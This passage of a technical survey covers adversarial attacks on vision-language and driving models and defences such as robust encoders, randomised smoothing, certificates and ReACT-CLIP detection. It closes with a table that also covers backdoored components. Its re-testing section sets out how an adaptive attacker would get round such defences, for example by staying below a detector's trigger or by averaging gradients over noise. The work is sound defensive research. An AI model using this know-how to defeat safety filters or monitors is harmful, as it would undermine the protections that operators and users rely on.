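| AdvXLCLIP-H | web pictures and captions | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairest comparison because it is the same size as CLIP. It scores one point lower than CLIP on clean captions, while FARE scores about 13 points lower. Under the ensemble attack, it scores three times as high as FARE. The old trade-off between clean performance and robustness has almost disappeared for captions, though not for reading text. Robustness is still far from complete, since the ensemble attack cuts the caption score by more than half.

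The columns also show that robustness scores depend heavily on the attack, with FARE's score falling from 48.6 under the single attack to 17.9 under the ensemble.

Malik and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on images and language together, and conclude that scale on images alone isn't enough. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of scale. The image-only encoder they put into LLaVA, ViT-B/16, was much smaller than the others and had seen far less data, so its poor result could come from its smaller scale. The claim that staying close to CLIP limits FARE has the same problem, because FARE also had much less adversarial training than AdvXLCLIP. Training with FARE's objective on web-scale data would show how much of the gap comes from the objective.

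It is also unclear how the FARE model in the table was prepared. The paper calls FARE a drop-in baseline but says that all the compared models went through LLaVA's standard training. If the connector and backbone could adapt to FARE too, the comparison is fairer than "drop-in" suggests.

The diagnostic has had little testing. It sorted the candidate encoders into a strong group and a weak one, and only one from the weak group was then used in LLaVA. The published diagnostic scores also omit the two AdvXLCLIP encoders that did best. A developer could reasonably use the diagnostic to reject poor candidates, but not yet to choose between good ones.

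The choice of encoder depends on what the operator can retrain. An operator who can only swap the encoder file can use FARE or one of its successors today. One who can also retrain LLaVA's later components gets much more protection from an AdvXLCLIP encoder and loses less performance on clean images.

### Is one component enough?

Hardening one encoder doesn't change the other components. A small study, *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether that matters for CLIP by retraining one encoder at a time. The task was to detect hateful captioned pictures, and performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of hateful items found with the share of flagged items that were hateful. The F1 score was 75.0 on clean inputs and fell to 62.3 when the pictures were attacked with projected gradient descent. Retraining the vision encoder with the text encoder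 frozen raised it to 71.7, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

The study claims that full recovery requires retraining both encoders, but its table doesn't show full recovery anywhere. When both images and text were attacked, retraining both encoders gave a score of 71.4, slightly below the 71.8 from retraining only the vision encoder. The results for FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack, support the claim better. Against FGSM on both inputs, retraining only the vision encoder gave 62.1, no better than the 62.6 without any defense, while retraining both gave 69.9. It is strange that retraining only the vision encoder worked against the stronger attack but not the weaker one. The table doesn't report repeated runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

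*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to UniAD, a driving model whose components track objects, map the road, predict movement, predict which space will be occupied and plan the car's path. Ordinary adversarial training alters only the camera images. This method also adds noise at four of the connections between components, so that each component learns to cope with bad input from the one before it. The noise at every point is chosen to increase the total error of all the components. The method also adjusts how much each component's error counts during training, so that none improves at the expense of the others.

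The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the correct one over the next three seconds. VAD is a second driving model with less clearly divided components, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks.

| Model | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | altered images only | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
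| UniAD | noise at every component | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | ordinary | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD | altered images only | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD | noise at every component | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

Training every component of UniAD worked better than training on altered images alone, both with and without an attack. Leaving out the noise at any one of the five points raised the error under attack from 1.72 metres to between 1.93 and 2.17 metres, so all five contributed. It is less certain which point matters most. In 20 repeated runs, it was the connection from the tracker to the movement predictor, but in another of the paper's tests, leaving out the noise on the images did slightly more harm.

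The results for VAD are hard to trust. After the new training, its error was lower under PGD than on clean images, which suggests that the attack, with only five steps, was too weak to be a fair test. The hardened VAD also had a higher planning error on clean images (1.08) than the ordinary one had under that attack (0.93). The paper's text claims a gain of 0.58 metres for VAD, but the largest gain over the ordinary model in its table of attacks is 0.11.

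The other obstacle is computing time. Training UniAD for one pass through the data took a full day on eight data-centre graphics cards, and the method needed three passes.

Malik and colleagues studied the same question in vision-language models in 2026. They trained LLaVA's connector and backbone on adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, keeping the encoder frozen. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

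| Encoder | Connector and backbone | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary training | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| CLIP | adversarial training | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.5 | about 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ordinary training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With the ordinary CLIP encoder, training the later components almost halved the clean caption score and gave no protection. This makes sense if the attack can move CLIP's output nearly anywhere. The later components then receive input that contains little information about the picture, and they can reduce their error most easily by relying on it less. With a robust encoder, the same training helped by 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 points on questions.

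Updating the encoder along with the other components lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder's robust features need to stay frozen at this stage. So it is better to harden the encoder first, then train the later components around it if the few additional points justify the extra training.

### Does the language model decide the outcome anyway?

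Arokiaraj and colleagues hold that the language backbone determines whether an attack succeeds, and argue that a defence confined to the encoder therefore has no access to the signal that decides the outcome. Their evidence has weaknesses, and their conclusion wouldn't follow even if their account were right, because a defence that reduces the disturbance in every picture doesn't need to predict which ones will fail.

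Replacing CLIP with FARE is the cleanest test of where robustness comes from, because the connector and backbone stay the same. In experiments by Schlarmann and colleagues, this change raised LLaVA's caption score from 3.1 to 40.9 at 4/255, against an attack that could also use the backbone's gradients. When Malik and colleagues instead left CLIP unchanged and hardened everything after it, robustness did not improve. These results indicate that the backbone is not the main source of robustness.

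A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Even with the best hardened encoder, attacks still halve the caption score, and how the backbone handles the remaining damage affects the answer. Malik and colleagues found that also training the later components helped more with questions than with captions, as one would expect if the backbone has more influence on answers to questions. They also found that FARE's protection against targeted attacks largely fails at the larger budget of 8/255.

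Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest putting a detector between the connector and the backbone instead. They base this on a probe that separated susceptible pictures from resistant ones with an AUC of 0.858. This means the probe would rank a random susceptible picture above a random resistant one 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But all the pictures in that test were under attack, whereas a detector has to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. They also warn that the groups were defined partly by the same features that the probe uses, which may inflate its score.

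The study tested Qwen2.5-VL with its ordinary encoder, while the gains from hardening were measured mostly on LLaVA, so the claim and the evidence against it haven't yet been compared on the same model. A direct test would be to give Qwen2.5-VL a hardened encoder, leave its backbone unchanged and repeat the attack. If the word "coconut" then appeared in almost none of the descriptions, instead of 38 out of 200, the claim would not hold for Qwen2.5-VL.

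## Defending without retraining, and testing the defended model again

Some operators can't retrain an encoder because they lack the data or hardware, or because other products depend on the same weights. They can still change how the product handles each incoming picture. One approach averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of the picture. Another looks for signs of an attack and corrects the encoding. An advantage of averaging is that it can come with a robustness certificate.

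### How randomised smoothing works

Researchers first developed randomised smoothing for classifiers. The system adds random Gaussian noise to a picture, classifies the result, repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise and returns the most common class. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the intuition. A small change to the picture can alter any single classification, but the vote depends on a whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small change barely moves the cloud. If a share *p* of the copies, more than half, vote for the winning class, no change of total size below

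$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is 0.64.

Since *p* can only be estimated, the certificate uses a lower limit for it. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the true share is at least 0.893 with 99 per cent confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.62.

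This radius limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, so it can't be compared directly with the perturbation budgets used so far. Pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255, the smallest possible change, gives an L2 norm of 1.52. A radius of 0.62 is too small to cover that, though it covers a change of 4/255 to about 1,560 of the values.

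### Smoothing the encoder

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply the idea to an encoder, whose output is a list of numbers and not a class. Their method has four steps:

1. Scale every encoding to length 1.
2. Encode many noisy copies of the picture and average the results. This average is the smoothed encoding, *ê(x)*.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each noisy copy's encoding and the clean picture's encoding, and take the mean, *c*.
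4. Convert the mean to a score between 0 and 1, *S* = (1 + *c*)/2.

For any altered picture *x′* whose total change is at most *r*, the guarantee is

$$\cos\big(\hat e(x'),\, e(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(*S*) is greater than *r*/*σ*. The proof relies on the fact that averaging over Gaussian noise evens out even an erratic encoder. When the picture moves by *r*, Φ⁻¹(*S*) can fall by at most *r*/*σ*. Converting back gives a lower limit on the average similarity. The average of several encodings of length 1 is never longer than 1, and dividing by a shorter length only raises the cosine, so the limit also holds for the smoothed encoding.

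Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a photograph have an average similarity of 0.9 to the clean encoding. Then *S* is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(*S*) is 1.645. For a change of total size 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is 2Φ(1.145) − 1, or about 0.75. For a change of 0.5, it is about 0.48. The guaranteed similarity stays above 0.5 for changes of total size up to 0.485. If the attacker spreads a change of that size equally over the image, each pixel changes by about a third of 1/255.

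A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 is also modest. In the ImageBind experiment by Dou and colleagues, unrelated photographs already had an average similarity of 0.42 to a picture of a tiger. Encoders differ, so an assessor should measure the similarity between unrelated pictures before judging how strong a certificate's guarantee is.

### What the added denoiser contributes

Ordinary encoders react strongly to noise, which keeps *S* low. Xia and colleagues therefore add two small networks and leave the encoder frozen. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it. A mapper then moves the encoding closer to that of the clean picture, while keeping its statistics similar so that later components can still use it. The table shows results for *σ* = 0.5, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The last two columns give the share of pictures with a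 guaranteed similarity above 0.5.

| Encoder | Average radius, smoothing alone | Average radius, with both networks | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

The training and test images came from the same 50 ImageNet classes, so the added networks may do worse on unfamiliar images. The certificates also cover each encoder's single summary encoding, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens. The paper describes a confidence limit for ordinary randomised smoothing but not for its own score. A standard correction at 99 per cent confidence would lower the example's score from 0.95 to about 0.935 and its radius from 0.485 to 0.42.

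Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected encoders directly. At a total change of 2, equal to about 1.3/255 at every pixel, 98 per cent of CLIP's encodings kept a similarity above 0.5 under the stronger of two attacks. The share fell to 58.2 per cent at 4 and 5.4 per cent at 8 (about 5/255). The protection extends well beyond what the certificate proves, but little of it remained at the sizes of change common in attacks on LLaVA.

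### From a bound on features to a bound on the answer

A bound on the encoding becomes a bound on the answer only if the later components are known to tolerate that much change. The simplest case is a system that compares the encoding with a list of texts and picks the closest. If the clean encoding has similarity *a* to the winning text and *b* to a rival, and the two texts have similarity *ρ* to each other, the winner stays ahead whenever the attacked encoding's similarity to the clean one exceeds

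$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.77, and the photograph in the example has a certified radius of 0.22. With *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.995. The same photograph and encoder then have no certificate, because even the smallest change might let the rival win.

The experiments show the same contrast. With CLIP and a small classifier trained on the 50 ImageNet classes, smoothing certified the correct class for 79.0 per cent of pictures against a total change of 0.25. The figure was 10.8 per cent when CLIP had to pick the right caption from COCO, where many captions are nearly alike, in a test that used weaker noise (*σ* = 0.25). Without smoothing, CLIP picked the right caption for 56.1 per cent of clean pictures.

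Nobody seems to have a useful threshold for LLaVA. The inequality from Mei and colleagues gives the smallest possible change in the output of a single-matrix connector, but a certificate requires the largest. For one matrix, the largest singular value would give that bound. The language backbone is much harder to bound, because a small change in its input can change one word, and every later word depends on that one. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't cover open-ended answers.

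### Smoothing LLaVA's encoder in practice

They therefore tested LLaVA-1.5-7B by experiment, with only eight noisy copies per picture and *σ* = 0.25. The attacker had access to the encoder and both added networks, and tried to make the model describe or choose something specific. The table gives percentage accuracy under FOA, the most damaging of the three attacks overall, at 16/255. The question-answering test uses ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

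| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, attacked | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 92 | 1 | 92 | 65 | 19 |
| Classification | 92.4 | 3.8 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 24.8 |
| Science questions | 54 | 22 | 54 | 43 | 32 |

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of smoothing, which appears to beat adversarial fine-tuning by a wide margin with no loss of performance on clean pictures. The attacks ran in their original configurations, which their designers chose for models without this defence, and the paper doesn't mention averaging the attack's gradient over the noise. All three attacks were targeted, which makes them harder to carry out than untargeted ones, and none used the language backbone's gradients. At 32/255, the smoothed model's classification accuracy dropped to 35.2 per cent.

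The certificates don't cover a change of 16/255 to every value of a 336 by 336 picture. Such a change has a total size of about 36, while CLIP's average certified radius at this noise level was 0.267.

A similar doubt applies to the ImageNet classifier. At a total change of 16, the stronger attack left only 0.6 per cent of CLIP's encodings with a similarity above 0.5, yet the classifier still reached 86.2 per cent accuracy. The attack was designed to move the encoding away from the clean one in any direction, not specifically across a boundary between classes. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who tries to change the predicted class.

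The added running time is modest because only the encoder runs repeatedly, while the backbone runs once. On an A6000 graphics card, LLaVA took 0.53 seconds per picture with one noisy copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64. At that rate, the 10,000 copies used for a certificate would take about nine minutes.

### Smoothing the whole model's output

An assessor who wants a guarantee about the answer can smooth the complete model instead. But a language model rarely writes the same sentence twice, so almost every noisy copy would produce a different answer. Seferis and colleagues therefore sort the answers into a few classes. A content filter's answers can be "harmful" or "harmless", and a robot with a short list of commands has one class per command. For free text, a second language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The ordinary formula for *R* then applies to the vote among the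 classes.

The second model will sometimes put an answer in the wrong group. If it errs at a rate *η* in both directions and *q* is the share of votes it reports, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

With *q* = 0.90 and *η* = 0.05, *p* is 0.944. Random errors pull the reported share towards one half, so the uncorrected figure is a cautious estimate, and Seferis and colleagues prove that it remains valid for any *η* below 0.5. But the proof assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 88 per cent of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels a fifth of the harmful answers harmless but never labels a harmless answer harmful. The reported share would be 90.4 per cent, which is too high. An assessor should therefore measure the two error rates separately.

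The usual recommendation is 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies, and here the model must generate a complete answer for each one. At 0.53 seconds each, 10,000 answers from LLaVA would take almost an hour and a half without batching. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can suffice with little loss, but the largest radii need more copies. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the radius is 1.5*σ* if all of 100 copies agree, compared with 3.2*σ* if all of 10,000 agree.

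The certificate covers only the result of the vote, so it protects users only if the product runs the vote. Voting is practical for a filter or a robot with few commands. It suits OpenVLA less well, because each of its seven movement values has 256 bins and the votes would scatter over neighbouring bins.

### When the picture and the text both change

An attacker may be able to alter the text as well as the picture, and separate certificates for each can't simply be combined. Suppose 60 per cent of noisy copies of an input count as unsafe. If changing the picture can lower that share by at most 50 percentage points, and changing the text can also lower it by at most 50, then at least 10 per cent still count as unsafe after either change alone, but both changes together might leave none.

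Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate. They add Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replace some of the text tokens. For each noisy pair *z*, they consider how much more likely it is to arise from the attacked input than from the clean one. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, this ratio is a product:

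$$\gamma(z) = \gamma_{text}(z)\cdot\gamma_{image}(z)$$

Among classifiers that flag the same share of clean copies, the one an attack would harm most flags exactly the pairs whose *γ* is below some cut-off. Finding that cut-off gives the worst case for both changes at once. The calculation takes under a second, so nearly all the time goes to running the model.

They tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, on picture-text pairs that it judged unsafe only when it saw both together. On 100 such pairs, the average certified picture radius was 3.76 with one token added to the end of the text, compared with 3.99 for picture-only smoothing. The average certified number of added tokens was 3.07, compared with 3.26 for text-only smoothing. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33.

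These radii look large compared with those for feature smoothing, mainly because of the decision rule. The smoothed filter flags an input if more than 0.0046 per cent (about one in 22,000) of its noisy copies count as unsafe. With *σ* = 1, an input with half its noisy copies counted as unsafe has a picture-only radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. A filter this sensitive could also flag a lot of harmless material, so an operator needs to measure how often that happens on ordinary traffic first.

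Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter directly and didn't break the certificate. But they estimated the attack's progress from 1,000 noisy copies, too few to measure a probability that small. Certification took about 500 seconds per input on a data-centre graphics card, or 44 seconds in a faster version with smaller guarantees.

### Correcting only the suspicious pictures

ReACT-CLIP gives no certificate, but it needs only 14 runs of the encoder per picture. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, designed it for CLIP as a classifier. It relies on the way an attacked picture responds to noise. Weak noise often moves the encoding of an attacked picture surprisingly little, while stronger noise moves it much further. If *d_low* and *d_high* are the distances the encoding moves under the two noise levels, the signal is

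$$r = \frac{d_{high}-d_{low}}{d_{low}}$$

In an invented example, the encoding of a clean photograph moves by 0.20 and then 0.26, so *r* is 0.3. The encoding of an attacked photograph moves by 0.10 and then 0.40, so *r* is 3.

The same number, *r*, also sets the strength of the correction. The method encodes ten copies of the picture with added noise of strength 0.03 + 0.042*r*, then averages the encodings. For the attacked photograph, the noise strength is about 0.16. The method then moves the original encoding to this average and the same distance past it, on the assumption that the attack pushed it in the opposite direction. Earlier methods used one noise strength for every picture, which suited only a narrow range of attacks.

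Correcting a clean picture can make a correct classification wrong, so ReACT-CLIP first checks for signs of an attack. Because *r* alone does not separate clean pictures well from weakly attacked ones, the method also makes a slightly shifted, blurred and recoloured copy and measures how much the class probabilities change. It corrects the encoding only if *r* plus this measure reaches 0.7. This rule left 95.4 per cent of clean pictures uncorrected and detected 93.2 per cent of attacks at 1/255, counting only pictures that CLIP had classified correctly.

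The table gives accuracy, in per cent, averaged over 12 image collections. Defend-CLIP is an earlier method that uses *r* only to decide whether to apply a fixed correction.

| Attack budget | CLIP | Defend-CLIP | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 1/255 | 3.4 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
| 4/255 | 0.1 | 46.9 | 61.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 59.9 |
| 16/255 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 59.8 |

The flat last column is a reason for caution, as it was for the targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision. Malik and colleagues computed every attack on ordinary CLIP, as someone unaware of the defence would, so the attackers couldn't exploit the larger budgets, which only made the attacks easier to notice. The paper acknowledges this limit, and its results are good evidence about attackers who use a public CLIP and never learn what else the product does.

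An informed attacker would look for a perturbation that changes the class while keeping the total below 0.7, so that the correction never starts. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on ReACT-CLIP, so how well it would resist one is unknown. The method also needs a list of classes and works on CLIP's summary encoding, so it would need substantial changes to protect LLaVA.

### Testing the defended model again

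The adaptive attack matters most for defences like these, because Seferis and colleagues note that most defences without a proof have eventually been broken. The re-test repeats the earlier tests on the complete product, with the defence included as one more component.

1. Compute the attack through everything the defence adds, including the denoiser, the noise and any correction. A yes-or-no decision such as ReACT-CLIP's has no useful gradient, so replace it with a gradual one during the search. Run one attack that tries to defeat the correction and another that tries to avoid triggering it.
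2. Average over the defence's randomness. With *K* draws of noise *n_k*, use the gradient

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L(x+\delta;\, n_k)$$

A single draw can point the search in a largely random direction, and 25 draws cut that random error to a fifth. Double *K* until the damage stops growing, then score each picture several times with fresh noise.
3. Try pictures built against the undefended model and against FARE and TeCoA. If any of them does more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack isn't working properly.
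4. As in the earlier tests, increase the budget until the defence fails, keep the most damaging result for each picture and score the final answer.
5. Report the clean scores before and after adding the defence for every task the product performs, the time per picture, and how often the defence alters a clean picture.
6. If the defence has a certificate, attack inside the certified radius too. If the attack succeeds there, the code or the calculation is wrong, or the product uses too few noisy copies to match the proof.

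Scoring needs particular care when a defence corrects encodings. Malik and colleagues found that two earlier methods were credited with correct answers on pictures that CLIP had misclassified before any attack. An attack pushes the encoding away from the true class even when the model already had the class wrong. A correction that reverses the push can overshoot into the true class, which the test counts as a success. At strong settings, this raised the measured accuracy under attack to 85.3 per cent, although CLIP gets only 66.5 per cent right on clean pictures. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, it raised the measured accuracy by up to 4.5 points. Testers can avoid this by attacking only the pictures that the undefended model gets right and passing the others through unaltered.

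### Which defence for which attack

The last column of the table gives the main cost or limit that an operator should check before choosing.

| Route of attack | Defence | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture; only the encoder file can change | FARE encoder | LLaVA's caption score 40.9 instead of 3.1 under a whole-model attack at 4/255 | About 13 points on clean captions, and more on reading text |
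| Altered picture; later components can be retrained | AdvXLCLIP encoder | Caption score 57.2 instead of 1.6 under the ensemble attack at 8/255 | Training LLaVA again |
| Altered picture; no retraining | Feature-space smoothing | Classification 87.2% instead of 3.8% at 16/255, without a full adaptive attack | About 0.4 seconds per picture; the proof covers only tiny changes to the encoding |
| Altered picture sent to a CLIP classifier | ReACT-CLIP | About 60% accuracy up to 16/255, against unaware attackers only | 14 encoder runs and about one point on clean pictures |
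| Altered picture; few possible answers | Smoothing the whole output | A proof about the voted answer | Usually 10,000 or more complete answers per input |
| Altered picture and text | Hybrid certificate | A joint proof, tested on a safety filter | About 500 seconds per input; a very sensitive filter |
| Altered picture sent to Segment Anything | Retraining 512 singular values | Mask overlap 35.0% instead of 6.4%, on pictures built against the original model | Up to 20 points on clean pictures with box prompts |
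| Backdoor in a component or its code | Trusted originals, hashes and a comparison of the code | Exposes undeclared changes, but not tampering in the original | Needs an independent source for the original |
| Backdoor in a connector that can't be replaced | Channel restoration | At most 1.7% of standard attacks still worked | Needs the original connector and 256 clean examples |
| Bit flips in memory | Error correction, checksums and reloading verified weights | Corrects or detects most faults, though one attack has defeated error correction | Up to 10% slower on an A6000, plus the time for checks |
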